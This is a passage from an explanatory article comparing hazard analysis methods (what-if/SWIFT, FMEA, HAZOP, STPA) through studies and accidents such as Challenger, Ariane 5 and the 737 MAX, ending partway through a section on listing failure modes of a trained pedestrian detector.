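The technique has also spread beyond industry. *Beyond FMEA* (Card, Ward and Clarkson, 2012) presented SWIFT to healthcare risk managers as a flexible, high-level alternative to FMEA. In an interview, *A new way to figure out what went wrong*, Card argued that hospitals devoted a lot of time to FMEA with no indication that the extra time improved results. This argument is a reason to compare the two methods, but it does not show that SWIFT, the faster one, finds as much as FMEA. A trial has since compared SWIFT with a healthcare version of FMEA.

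### Broader than FMEA but less exhaustive

Most what-if questions lead from an event to its effects, so the reasoning is mainly bottom-up. The question about the wind starts in the middle, with gas already in the air, and the team has to work back to the leak as well as forward to the operators. The question "How could chlorine get into the control room?" starts from the unwanted outcome and is top-down.

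The wider choice of starting points lets the team find accidents that an FMEA of the equipment would miss. That FMEA would list leaking, jamming and coming loose as failures of the coupling on the bleach line, but it would not list accepting an acid hose, because a coupling that does so and seals perfectly has not failed. The what-if team finds the danger by starting from what the driver might do. A process FMEA could find it too, because "connect the hose" is a step that can go wrong, but the team would first have to list every step of the delivery.

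The disadvantage is that the what-if method does not require the team to consider every part. The six rows for the bleach tank omit its vent, which could become blocked and let pressure build up during filling. An FMEA team would have considered the vent because it is on the parts list.

### How a study can fail

On 21 October 2016, a driver at the MGPI Processing plant in Atchison, Kansas, connected a sulfuric acid hose to the bleach line. According to the CSB's *MGPI Processing Case Study*, the two fill lines were the same size and about 46 centimetres apart. The operator had unlocked the acid line and left. The cap on the bleach line was already unlocked because it was missing a small ring that the padlock needed. The operator and the driver each assumed that only the correct line was unlocked. More than 140 people in the community sought medical attention, and authorities advised 11,000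 people to stay indoors.

A team could have accepted "the operator unlocks only the correct line" in its log sheet as an adequate safeguard and moved on to the next question without looking at the locks. Even an inspection might not have revealed the problem, since the CSB could not determine how long the ring had been missing. Couplings of different shapes would have protected the plant whether or not the lock worked. After the accident, MGPI and the delivery company chose a uniquely shaped connection for acid.

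The gas also entered the control room through an air intake close to the tanks and drove the operators out. This happened during a shift change, and the incoming operator's respirator was still in a locker. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) initially cited MGPI for a hazard analysis that had not properly addressed toxic vapours entering the control room. The process safety rule covered other chemicals in the building but neither of the two that reacted, so a company that analysed only what the rule covers could have left this delivery out of its analysis.

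The CSB made the most detailed criticism of a hazard study after a vessel exploded in 2008 at Bayer CropScience's pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia. It found that the plant's 2005 HAZOP had covered 37 sections in 12 meeting days of about six hours, or less than two hours per section. Most of the operators on the team attended for only a few hours.

The team assumed that two automatic interlocks would always stop chemicals from entering the vessel while it was too cold. But some operators bypassed them during start-up because, in their experience, the heater could not warm the vessel to the required temperature. The team knew that operators could change the control program and alarm settings without authorisation, but did not recommend restricting their access. It also recorded "no consequence" for a high concentration of pesticide residue in the feed, although the importance of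 controlling the concentration in the vessel came up at least five times in the plant's operating procedure.

A HAZOP is more systematic than a what-if analysis, so a lack of structure doesn't explain these mistakes. The team trusted its safeguards too much, and a what-if team with the same beliefs would have made the same mistakes. Asking "What if somebody has bypassed the interlock?" could have exposed the problem if the operators had answered candidly. The CSB recommended that Bayer validate every assumption and examine the intentional bypassing of safeguards in each scenario (*Status Change Summary*, 2017).

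Like Bayer, Tesoro relied on untested safeguards. *Deadly Tesoro refinery blast caused by high temp hydrogen attack*, an account of a draft CSB report in the trade magazine ISHN, describes hazard analyses that listed safeguards based on judgement, without verifying that they worked. A team can reduce this risk by asking when someone last tested each safeguard, whether it works during start-up and who can switch it off.

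Such checks don't help if the team never thinks of the hazard. In 2024, a runaway reaction at a food-colouring plant in Louisville, Kentucky, killed two workers. Insurance Journal's *Kentucky Food-Color Plant Was ‘Catastrophe Waiting to Happen,’ CSB Says* (2026) reports the CSB's conclusion that the company, Givaudan, had not recognised that such a reaction could happen. The prompt "material problems" would have helped only if somebody knew or found out how the chemicals could react.

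Accident investigations make missed questions look more obvious than they were. The National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012) warns that optimism can bias assessments made before an accident and hindsight can bias those made after it. These cases show how studies fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because investigators rarely write reports about accidents that a good question prevented.

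### Choosing between the methods

FMEA suits equipment, such as the brake-pressure sensor, that has a stable design, a complete parts list and clear functions. What-if analysis is better for operations that depend on people, procedures and surroundings, or for early designs that have no parts list yet. It also works well for a proposed change, because the team can concentrate on what will be different.

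In one day, a what-if session will usually cover more of the system than an FMEA, which might get through only a single component. The Ministry of Defence considers SWIFT most suitable for relatively simple failure scenarios and notes that teams most often use it alongside more structured methods. Saving time is a poor reason to skip the detailed analysis if a failure could kill many people.

FMEA works better than what-if analysis when managers need to compare hundreds of failures, because the FMEA team rates each one, while most what-if studies produce no numbers. A what-if team can add a risk matrix, which is a grid of likelihood against severity, but its categories rest on judgement, and multiplying them repeats the mistake behind the risk priority number.

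For the braking system, the team could use both methods. It might begin with a short what-if session with a mechanic and a test driver, asking what happens if a garage fits the wrong sensor or if one fault affects both sensors. It could then carry out an FMEA on the sensors, the wiring and the pump. The team would have the shared ground contact on the worksheet before anyone relied on the second sensor to catch errors in the first.

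## How well the methods have found failures in practice

A what-if session and an FMEA on a braking system will produce a long list of possible failures. Researchers can test such a list by giving the same task to a second team and seeing whether it writes a similar one, by comparing the list with failures that really happen, or by checking whether another method finds more. Many of the published tests come from hospitals, which took up FMEA in the 2000s and keep records of their own errors. These were process FMEAs, which examine steps that people carry out, so the results don't transfer directly to a component such as a pressure sensor.

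### Agreement between teams

In 2009, three pharmacy researchers asked two teams from the same English hospital trust to do separate FMEAs on the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. Both teams divided the process into the same five main steps, from starting the drug to stopping it. Each team listed 50 failures, but only 17 were on both lists, so either analysis alone would have missed 33 of the 83 failures on the two lists combined. The teams also rated the failures so differently that they would have worked on different problems first.

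Members of a single team disagree too. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* describes a study of lung radiotherapy at a UK centre, where a facilitator sent 34 failure modes to each team member for rating. For half of the failure modes, ratings of severity, occurrence or detection varied by more than 5 points on a 10-point scale. The team then met, agreed on final ratings, dropped two failure modes and added four. The finished worksheet shows only the agreed number, so a reader can't tell whether everyone chose a 5 or the team compromised between a 2 and an 8.

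Some of this disagreement is useful. *Failure modes and effects analysis for surface‐guided DIBH breast radiotherapy* reports that physicists and therapists gave significantly different detection ratings for 44 per cent of failure modes. The physicists' ratings were generally much higher, which means they expected more errors to escape notice. This is probably because they had designed many of the department's checks and knew what the checks did not cover. Averaging the two groups' ratings would lose that knowledge.

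Two sites can also have good reasons to rate the same failure differently. *A bi-institutional multi-disciplinary failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)* compared ratings at two institutions that gave the same kind of radiation treatment, and found that differences in the ratings often reflected how each institution worked. Local practice may also explain part of the disagreement over antibiotics, since the two teams came from different hospitals. It explains less well why their lists shared only a third of their entries, since both teams had described the same main steps.

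Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy*, tried to compare the results of 62 studies, three-quarters of which used FMEA, but found too little overlap. They extracted 579 high-risk failure modes in the treatment of patients, of which about 317 were distinct. Some of this variety was to be expected, because the studies covered different machines and used different thresholds for "high-risk".

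One team in the review carried out its FMEA twice. The first round produced 25 high-risk failure modes and the second produced 20, all of them new. The team defined "high-risk" as the top fifth of its ranking, so every round would produce some, however safe the process became. If its fixes for the first 25 worked, other failures would have moved up to replace them.

### Listed failures and real incidents

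Two teams could agree perfectly and still overlook the same failure. Shebl, Franklin and Barber, who had organised the antibiotic study, therefore compared the teams' lists with three years of reports in the trust's incident database (*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, 2012). Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 (59 per cent) were of a type that the teams had listed. Of the other nine, seven were omitted doses and two were prescriptions for the wrong route into the body. With so few incidents, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 39 and 77 per cent.

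Neither team listed an omitted dose, although it is one of the simplest failures a process can have and was the most common type in the incident data. The teams had relied on their own experience. Applying a guide word such as "missing" to the step "give the antibiotic" would have produced the failure mode at once, and so would looking through the incident database. Shebl and colleagues recommend that teams use sources such as audits and incident reports alongside their own knowledge.

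The incidents dated from January 2006 to January 2009, before the teams' work could have affected them. Later incidents would have been a less fair test, because any failure that the teams had listed and prevented would have been missing from the data, and the lists would have looked worse than they were.

The teams' ratings also differed from the incident reports in the database. The teams expected most of the failures to happen at least once a month, but the staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them about once a year. The teams gave most failures a severity between 5 and 7 out of 10, while the reports recorded no harm or minor harm.

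Neither gap proves the teams were wrong. Staff do not report most errors, and Shebl and colleagues cite a study in which a reporting system picked up only about 6 per cent of the adverse events that reviewers found in patients' records. The severity ratings measure different things, because an FMEA team tends to consider the worst that could happen, while an incident report describes what happened to one patient. The failure modes missing from the teams' analyses are better evidence against them, because the reported incidents show that those failures could happen.

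Shebl and colleagues also asked 56 other staff to review the results, but only three replied, all of them senior doctors. One pointed out that the teams had not considered failures to check for allergies or to record the patient's weight and age. Another questioned the evidence for the rating scales.

### SWIFT compared with FMEA

*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) compared SWIFT with a healthcare version of FMEA in a London service for patients who take warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Two teams of five, with the same mix of pharmacists, administrators and software developers, had the same facilitators and worked from the same diagram of the service's tasks. The SWIFT team identified 61 risks in two hours, and the FMEA team identified 72 in six hours, including lunch.

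Of the 61 SWIFT risks, 17 had a full match on the FMEA list, 11 had a partial match and 33 had none. The FMEA team gave 12 of its risks the highest rating and selected them for further analysis. None of these had a full match on the SWIFT list, and seven had no match at all, including failure to make sure the patient understands a new dose.

The SWIFT team found more risks per hour, but the FMEA team also rated every risk and decided which ones to analyse further. Potts and colleagues concluded that SWIFT seemed less effective, based partly on participants' feedback, which their paper reports inconsistently. According to the text, only FMEA participants thought that their session had identified new hazards, but in the table, all five SWIFT participants and four of the five FMEA participants thought so. Four FMEA participants but only one SWIFT participant said that the session had changed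 their understanding of the risks in their work.

The warfarin trial had only one team per method, so it can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the people. In the antibiotic study, both teams used FMEA and still shared only 34 per cent of the failures they found. If a partial match counts as half, the FMEA team in the warfarin trial found 37 per cent of the SWIFT team's risks, and the SWIFT team found 32 per cent of the FMEA team's. Teams using different methods therefore disagreed about as much as teams using the same method.

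Potts and colleagues also used the overlap to estimate how many risks both teams had missed. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping. If the FMEA team found 37 per cent of the risks on the SWIFT list, it may have found about 37 per cent of all the risks that exist. In that case its 72 risks come from a total of roughly

72 × 61 / 23 ≈ 190

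where 23 is the approximate number of matches. Together the two teams had found about 110, so some 80 risks would have been on neither list. The same calculation for the antibiotic teams gives 50 × 50 / 17, or about 147 failures, of which they had found 83.

These totals are rough because the calculation assumes that every risk is equally easy to find and that the two teams searched independently. In practice, both teams will notice the obvious risks, which increases the overlap and makes the estimated total too low. If the two methods lead the teams to different kinds of risk, the overlap shrinks and the estimated total is too high.

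The estimate also can't include risks that the shared diagram excluded. Earlier investigations and interviews had suggested that the most serious risks arose when patients moved between this service and others, such as their family doctors. The diagram covered only tasks under the service's own control, and these risks were largely absent from both lists. Someone in the FMEA session raised the general problem of patients' understanding, but the group set it aside because it didn't fit the steps, and it was left out of the final results. Neither team mentioned hygiene or needle injuries, although staff took blood samples. More time might not have helped with any of these, because the boundary was too narrow to include some of them and the diagram had no obvious place for others.

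### FMEA compared with STPA

*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) compared the two methods on a car's forward collision avoidance system, which is closer to the braking example. The system warns the driver of an obstacle and brakes if the driver does not respond. One researcher had already analysed it with STPA and identified 22 hazards. Another, who had not looked at those results, did an FMEA from the same system description and identified 21. They estimated that the two analyses took about the same time.

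Of the 30 rows in the table matching the two lists, 11 contain hazards found only with STPA, 8 contain hazards found only with FMEA, and 11 contain hazards found with both. The diagram instead shows 9 for STPA only, 8 for FMEA only and 13 for both. The counts differ because two of the STPA hazards were broad enough to match two FMEA hazards each, so 11 STPA hazards correspond to 13 FMEA hazards. The diagram subtracts 13 from both totals, which understates the number of hazards found only with STPA.

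Some of the matches are also debatable. The STPA list includes a malfunction caused by incorrect input from the object detection system, and the FMEA list includes erroneous output from the radar and camera. Both describe a detector that gives the controller wrong information, but the table lists them as separate hazards, each found by only one method.

The two analysts also disagreed about how much this failure matters. The FMEA analyst listed the effect of an erroneous radar and camera as no warning to the driver, with a severity of 3 out of 5 and an RPN of 18 out of a possible 125. Only one of the 21 rows scores lower. In the STPA results, the same kind of error is catastrophic because the car may not brake. The FMEA analyst traced the error to the warning light but not to the brakes. This was a mistake in using FMEA, which requires the analyst to trace the effect on the whole system.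 The same mistake is harder to make in STPA, which starts from the losses to avoid.

Three of the hazards found only with STPA involve unnecessary braking. STPA makes the analyst ask what happens if a command comes at the wrong moment. The old military checklist for FMEA contains a similar prompt, "operates too early", but most rows in this worksheet describe functions that fail to work or give wrong values. The hazards found only with FMEA include a failure to switch from automatic to manual braking, and an attacker who imitates one of the car's sensors.

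This table shows how much the lists overlapped in the three comparisons. For the warfarin service, partial matches count as half.

| Subject | Lists compared | Share of the first list also on the second | Share of the second list also on the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics | FMEA (50) and FMEA (50) | 34% | 34% |
| Warfarin service | SWIFT (61) and FMEA (72) | 37% | 32% |
| Collision avoidance | STPA (22) and FMEA (21) | 50% | 62% |

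The collision avoidance system was simpler, and both analysts wrote short lists of broad hazards, which are easier to match. The higher overlap for that system therefore does not mean that STPA and FMEA give more similar results than two FMEA teams do.

Sulaman and colleagues concluded that the methods complemented each other and that neither had found a type of hazard that the other could not. STPA produced more detailed causes, while FMEA also ranked the failures. Their study is useful partly because, as they point out, earlier comparisons that favoured STPA often involved people who had developed STPA. However, only one analyst used each method, and the two analysts had different amounts of experience. The study also had no record of real failures to check the lists against, so a longer list would not necessarily have been better.

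Counting entries is especially misleading when the methods use different units. One radiotherapy study in the review by Hindmarsh and colleagues used both methods on the same treatment. It listed 132 failure modes with FMEA, and 83 unsafe control actions and 472 causal scenarios with STPA. STPA found fewer problems than FMEA if a reader counts unsafe control actions, but more than three times as many if the reader counts causal scenarios.

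Engineers in the nuclear industry have responded by combining methods. Work for the Electric Power Research Institute, the US power industry's research body, compared six approaches to analysing digital control systems. In a presentation of the work recorded by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the presenters said that no single method was sufficient. The main approaches included event trees, which follow one starting event through the success or failure of each safeguard, and both functional and component FMEA. Engineers can begin a functional FMEA before they have chosen the equipment, but a component FMEA requires them to know what the equipment is.

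Sun, Li and Zio (2022), in *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods*, compared the four methods on automatic emergency braking. The functional resonance analysis method (FRAM) is used to study how ordinary variations in several functions can combine to cause problems. The study evaluated the methods with a technology acceptance model, which concerns whether people find a tool useful and are willing to use it. Engineers could have good practical reasons to prefer a method that finds fewer failures, so the comparison doesn't show which method finds the most.

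### Faulty rows in industry

The trials used either teams new to the methods or single analysts working for a study. Companies with long experience also produce poor worksheets. *Analysis of Systemic Failures in Application of Failure Modes and Effects Analysis* (Perreault and Gallegos, 2026) examined four worksheet rows from a large medical device manufacturer.

- One row dealt with software that steadies a moving image. The team correctly predicted that the processor might not keep up and that the system would crash. It gave the failure a detection rating of 1, the best possible, because it planned to test extreme cases. This brought the RPN down to 40, so the team accepted the risk. The tests proved ineffective, and the company had to correct the problem in a later release.
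- In a row about overheating, the failure mode was "System Shuts down". That is what the system is supposed to do when it gets too hot. A real failure would be that it did not shut down, or gave no warning beforehand.
- Another row concerned screen controls that the company had already used in earlier products. The failure mode and the cause were word for word the same. Team members called the row a "paperwork exercise", because they knew before they filled it in that they would not have to do anything.
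- The last row concerned an algorithm, partly based on AI, that marks boundaries in video. The planned safeguard was testing, which could not begin until developers had collected example videos and trained the algorithm. Nobody could predict how long that would take, and the project ran late.

Only the first of these rows shows a team that found a real failure and then rated it wrongly. In the overheating row, the team had not worked out what a failure would be. Perreault and Gallegos blame much of this on timing. The company required an FMEA early in development, when the team had a list of requirements but no detailed design. Standards call for an early start, while changes are still cheap, but they also require information that does not exist yet. Teams therefore fill the worksheet with guesses and have little reason to revisit them once a low score has allowed them to move on.

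Perreault and Gallegos would fix this by starting with requirements. For each failure mode, the team must state which requirement the system would violate and how. It analyses components later, once they exist. To save time, it would analyse only elements that are new to the company, that nobody has built before, or that the company is reusing under changed conditions. Perreault and Gallegos say that companies have tried this with good results, but they leave the data for a future paper. They chose their four rows as illustrations, so the rows do not show how common such mistakes are.

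Teams can also identify a failure well but recommend a weak fix. In the radiotherapy studies that Hindmarsh and colleagues reviewed, 62 per cent recommended new or changed procedures, 54 per cent more checks and 44 per cent training. Few proposed redesigning the process to remove the source of the error. This is understandable because hospitals often can't change the machines they buy, but each added check takes staff time and depends on somebody doing it properly.

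### Three accidents

Three well-documented accidents show where in this chain an analysis can fail. On 28 January 1986 the Space Shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, and its seven crew members died. Two rubber rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, letting hot gas escape.

NASA's analysis had identified this failure. The agency used its FMEAs to compile a critical items list of parts whose failure could destroy the vehicle. In December 1982 it reclassified the joint from a part with a back-up to a part without one, because tests had shown that the second ring might not seal. The entry listed the loss of the mission, vehicle and crew as the possible effect. A few months later NASA waived its requirement for a back-up, and the Shuttle continued to fly, even after engineers found damaged rings on several flights.

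The response failed in this case, but the form of the list made a poor response easier. In *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988), the National Research Council found that NASA's decisions on waivers were subjective and had few consistent criteria, and that the written reasons for keeping a part leaned towards proving the design safe, sometimes despite significant evidence to the contrary. The list's categories reflected how bad a failure would be and whether there was a back-up, but not how likely the failure was, so a joint with a record of damage was in the same category as parts that had never given any trouble. The council recommended that NASA set priorities within the list and estimate probabilities.

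The number of critical items was still a problem when the Shuttle Columbia was lost in 2003. The accident investigation board reported that 4,222 items were in the two most critical categories and that 3,233 of them, about three-quarters, had waivers. Waivers were so common that managers could learn little from whether an item had one. NASA had left more than a third of the waivers unreviewed for ten years.

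The first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5, on 4 June 1996, failed because of software reused from Ariane 4. Two computers that measured the rocket's position and motion, one of them a back-up, ran this software on the same data. The software converted a value related to horizontal speed into a format that could hold nothing above 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so the value became too large. Both computers shut down about 37 seconds after the main engine ignited, the back-up a fraction of a second before the other. The computer that steered the rocket then treated diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles so far that the rocket broke apart.

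The inquiry board, led by Jacques-Louis Lions, found that the computer was designed to shut down after an error because the Ariane programme habitually considered only random hardware failures. Shutting down makes sense for such a failure because a healthy back-up can take over. An ordinary FMEA would have listed the back-up as a safeguard against "computer stops" and rated the effect as mild. This reasoning assumes one independent failure at a time, but both computers had the same software error.

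A more careful use of FMEA could still have exposed the error. The developers had looked at seven values that might become too large and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected because they believed physical limits or a wide margin would keep those values small enough, as they had on Ariane 4. The rule Perreault and Gallegos propose for parts reused under changed conditions would have required a new analysis of this software.

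The Boeing 737 MAX accidents came from an assumption about people. The aircraft had a function called MCAS, which used one sensor at a time and pushed the nose down if that sensor indicated that the nose was too high. In October 2018, a sensor on a Lion Air flight read about 21 degrees too high, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the aircraft crashed into the sea. An Ethiopian Airlines aircraft crashed in March 2019 after another false sensor reading. The two accidents killed 346 people.

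Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate when it should not. Its hazard assessment classified the effect in normal flight as "major", two levels below "catastrophic", because Boeing expected pilots to recognise the movement and correct it. Indonesia's accident investigators noted in their 2019 report that the rules required an FMEA and a fault tree only for failures in the two most severe classes, so Boeing did not have to do this more rigorous analysis.

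The US National Transportation Safety Board found a related gap the same year. Boeing had tested pilots' reactions in a simulator by making the stabiliser move, but had not simulated the sensor fault that could cause the movement. A false reading also sets off other alarms, which compete for the pilots' attention. A row for "sensor reads high" would have given the team a reason to list all of the fault's effects, including the alarms.

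In this case, Boeing's use of the methods failed when it decided how much analysis to do. The assumption that a pilot will correct the movement resembles the entry "no effect, the driver will brake" in an FMEA of emergency braking. Boeing's assumption had more influence, because it helped determine whether anyone had to examine the failure in detail.

### The case for FMEA

The Challenger joint also counts in FMEA's favour, because engineers identified how it could fail and correctly described the result more than three years before the accident. FMEA is also well suited to the 737 sensor, which has few ways to fail and a clear path from a false reading to the controls.

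Two hardware teams analysing a connector can start from the same published list of failure modes. They may disagree about the effects, but the failure modes they list are unlikely to overlap by only a third. The antibiotic teams had no such list and had to come up with their own failure modes. Their low agreement therefore suggests that FMEA may be less consistent for items without an established list of failure modes, but it is much weaker evidence against using FMEA on electronic parts.

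Simulation tools can help engineers identify the effects of failures. Bombarda, Conti and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Modes and Effects Analysis*, describe an FMEA of an electric bicycle's control system, in which engineers inserted 13 realistic faults into a computer model and simulated their effects. For five of the faults, the simulated effects differed from what the engineers had expected. This suggests that if they had filled in the effects column from memory, more than a third of the entries might have been wrong or incomplete.

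Direct evidence that FMEA prevents accidents is scarce. Färlin‐Helin, Narsakka and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, report eight analyses in a Finnish children's hospital, which produced 59 failure modes and 52 corrective actions. They observe that studies usually recommend such actions but seldom report whether failures became less frequent afterwards. Lack of time also limited the method's use, stopping seven of the 19 topics that staff had proposed.

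The evidence is missing partly because accident records don't contain failures that were prevented. If a team notices that a connector will corrode and the designers seal it before the car goes on sale, the records will contain no collisions from that cause, just as they would if the connector had never been a danger. The failures in the records are the ones that the team missed or that managers decided to accept.

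Rare accidents also make a fair trial very difficult. Suppose that ten plants use FMEA and ten similar plants do not, and that a plant without it has a serious accident once every ten years on average (illustrative figures). Over five years, the plants without FMEA should have about five accidents in total. If FMEA prevents half of all accidents, the plants with it should have two or three. But even if it prevented none, they would have two or fewer about one time in eight by chance. Researchers would need many more plants or years, and companies would have to agree to go without hazard analysis.

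A more practical test is to give several teams a design with a flaw that has already caused trouble elsewhere, without telling them about the flaw, and count how many find it. Nobody has to wait for an accident, and the results would also show whether each team traced the flaw to the right effect and rated it highly enough for somebody to act.

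## Listing the failure modes of a trained model

Like the antibiotic teams, a team analysing a pedestrian detector has no published list of failure modes to start from. It must first decide what to treat as the component. It could choose the chip that runs the detector, the trained model as a single function, or the application around the model, which prepares the images and acts on the results.

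The choice determines which failures can appear on the worksheet. A memory cell losing its value is a failure of the chip, while a missed pedestrian is a failure of the model and can happen even when the chip works perfectly. If the model briefly loses a pedestrian behind a lamp post and the tracking software treats her as a new person when she reappears, that is a failure of the application. A team can analyse all three and join the results, as with the sensor and the controller.

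### The chip

Chips that run AI models suit ordinary FMEA because engineers can count them, watch them fail and replace them. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) reports that Meta measures how often its newer AMD chips make training runs fail, how much unplanned downtime they have and how often staff replace them. Meta uses the same measures for its Nvidia chips.

The most troublesome failure mode is silent data corruption, in which a chip returns a wrong result without signalling an error. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) lists hidden defects in the silicon, ageing circuits and aggressive voltage or frequency settings among the causes. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) reports measurements from Google's data centres and estimates that about one in every 1,000 chips can corrupt data silently. AI chips that Google knew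 to be defective produced a median of 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours, or about one every 1,090 hours.

A data centre with 10,000 such chips (an illustrative figure) would have about ten that corrupt data. At the median rate, those ten would together produce a wrong output every four or five days. Averaged over all 10,000 chips, that is less than one error per million chip-hours, but the average is misleading because the same few chips produce the errors repeatedly. The remedy is to remove those chips, but they are hard to find. On one of Google's server platforms, testing before deployment found only 12 per cent of the defective machines, while monitoring for suspicious events found 49 per cent. A team that gave this failure a good detection rating because of the tests would have greatly overestimated its chance of catching the fault.

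Engineers can also estimate what share of failures falls into each mode. Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, simulated permanent faults in a data-centre graphics chip by fixing single points in its circuits at 0 or 1. About 28,000 of the simulations ended in a detected error or a hang, and about 25,000 in silent corruption. Of the corrupted values, 51 per cent were zeros, 48 per cent were other valid numbers and 1 per cent were infinities or the code for "not a number".

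Software can easily check for those special values, but most corrupted values would pass. The check would still catch more than 1 per cent of the corrupted runs, because an average run contained about 24,000 wrong values and one special value is enough to flag the run. Faults in the control circuits often corrupted between 20 and 75 per cent of the affected processor block's output, mostly by turning it to zeros, while faults in the arithmetic circuits usually changed fewer values.

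For the chip in the car, a team could therefore write separate rows for "returns zeros" and "returns a plausible wrong number". The cause could be a hidden defect, and the team could check for errors by running the calculation twice on separate hardware, which doubles the computing. The team should not copy the data-centre figures, because Tung and colleagues spread their faults over the circuits and ran small test programs, so the proportions they found are not those of real breakdowns. Safety-critical systems also often have more redundancy than the chips Google measured.

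### Single weights and neurons

Training sets the values of the detector's millions of weights, which are numbers that connect simple units called neurons. Nobody can specify what a single weight is supposed to do and within what limits, so nobody can say when one has failed. An analyst therefore can't fill in a row for every weight, even though the 1980 military standard might seem to call for it by telling analysts to go down to the lowest level at which a failure could kill someone.

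Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, examined how the main functional safety standard for cars applies to machine learning. They point out that if a neuron randomly changes its connections while the car is in use, the fault is a conventional one in the software that runs the network. In an FMEA, it belongs on the worksheet for that software, just as a flipped bit belongs on the worksheet for the memory. Engineers can still change weights at random to test how well the detector tolerates such faults.

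Retraining can also make a worksheet based on a network's internals useless. Even if engineers found a group of neurons that responded to legs, retraining on slightly different images could produce a network that recognises people just as well without such a group. A worksheet based on the detector's function would need only new test results.

The same reasoning limits how much of a car one model should replace. Some developers have trained a single network to turn camera images directly into steering commands. If such a network controlled the brakes, the team's worksheet would have one item covering everything from image to command. The team could record that the car did not brake, but not whether the network had missed the pedestrian or misjudged the distance. Salay and colleagues recommended that the standard not encourage such designs.

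### One failure mode or many

When the item is the whole detector, the team has to list the ways it can fail. Salay and colleagues argued that a learned component can fail in only one way, by giving an incorrect output for some input. It can have unusual faults, such as a poor training set or an unsuitable network structure, but these can only raise its error rate. Most software failures also take this form, so Salay and colleagues concluded that the failure analysis of a learned component is no different from that of other software and that the standard's existing advice applies.

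The argument is correct, but it doesn't settle the matter, because an FMEA is for more than deciding whether a wrong output could hurt somebody. A designer who reads "wrong output" on a worksheet has little to act on.

A single row also makes the ratings meaningless, because it combines the severity of the worst error with the frequency of all errors. The team must rate severity by the worst potential consequence, so the row gets a 9 or 10 for a missed pedestrian in the road. But the team must rate occurrence by how often the detector makes any error, and most of its errors are harmless, such as drawing a box slightly too wide around somebody on the pavement.

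Different errors can also need opposite remedies. The detector gives each possible pedestrian a score and marks only those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold means fewer missed pedestrians, but it also makes the car brake more often for people who are not there. The team needs a separate row for each error to see that it is exchanging one danger for another, because a single row would show only the change in total errors.

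In 2019, two of the three researchers, Salay and Czarnecki, worked with Angus to introduce a more detailed approach, a version of FMEA for classifiers called CFMEA. The survey *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) describes it as a way to identify the failure modes and risk levels of a self-driving car's perception models.

### Dividing the row

A natural way to list a classifier's failure modes is to pair each true class with each wrong class the model could report. A vehicle's classifier with five classes (pedestrian, cyclist, car, post and empty road) has 20 possible confusions. Reporting a pedestrian as empty road could be fatal, while reporting a cyclist as a pedestrian may not change the braking. The team can concentrate on the confusions that change what the vehicle does.

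A detector also has to get position and timing right, which a list of confusions does not cover. Its errors include missing a person, marking one who isn't there, giving the wrong class or position, responding late, and attaching a high score to a wrong output.

Guide words can produce similar rows and reduce the chance that the team forgets one. In *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, Molloy and McDermid (2022) reinterpreted the HAZOP guide words for cameras and learned models. "No" means that the system fails to identify a relevant object, "as well as" means that it reports an object that is not there, and "other than" means that it assigns the wrong class. "Reverse" covers a person walking towards the car when the system reports them walking away. The other words are "more", "less", "part of", "early", "late" and a new one, "intermittent", for objects that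 appear in some images and not in others.

The words "no", "less" and "part of" overlap because they all describe missed objects, and Molloy and McDermid suggest that experience may reduce several of the words to false positives and false negatives. No word clearly prompts the team to ask what happens if the detector puts a pedestrian ten metres too far away, because "more", which could refer to any quantity in HAZOP, here refers to the number of objects.

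Their best argument for "intermittent" is the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car hit in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The car's system kept changing its classification of her and discarded the record of her earlier movement each time, so it predicted her path poorly. A row for "class changes from image to image" would have led engineers to check how the rest of the software handled each change, whereas a row for "wrong class" would have directed them to the classifier. They could have fixed the handling of these changes without improving the classifier.

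Car makers already have prompts in the AIAG and VDA handbook, which lists seven ways a function can fail: none, partial, degraded over time, intermittent, unintended, exceeding and delayed. Campean, Yildirim and colleagues (2024), in *Extending the function failure modes taxonomy for intelligent systems with embedded AI*, applied these to a cruise control that reads traffic signs. They found that "degraded" and "exceeding" lose their separate meaning when the output is a category, because a sign reading can only be right or wrong, not too high like a pressure. They also added "early" to the list.

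This reasoning holds for a single output. Over many outputs, a detector's performance can degrade, for example in winter, when nights are longer and coats are heavier. "Exceeding" also remains useful for the numbers a detector reports with each class, including distance and score.

### Seven rows for the pedestrian detector

Before listing failures, the team needs to specify the detector's function and its limits, but it can do so only partly. It can require the detector to mark pedestrians up to 60 metres away within a fifth of a second (illustrative figures), but it cannot fully define a pedestrian. Salay and colleagues note that people learn such categories partly from examples, which is why engineers use machine learning for the task. They suggest partial rules that can catch some errors, such as requiring a pedestrian to be less than nine feet tall.

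The illustrative entries below are for a car that also has a radar. Its controller normally waits for the radar to confirm an object before braking, but brakes at once if the detector's score is very high.

| Failure mode | Guide word | Where it is likely | Effect on the controller | Effect on the car | Existing check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses a pedestrian | no | dark clothing at night | has no reason to brake | hits the pedestrian | none |
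| Marks a pedestrian who is not there | as well as | posters, reflections | prepares to brake | none if the radar finds nothing; otherwise the car behind may hit it | radar must confirm |
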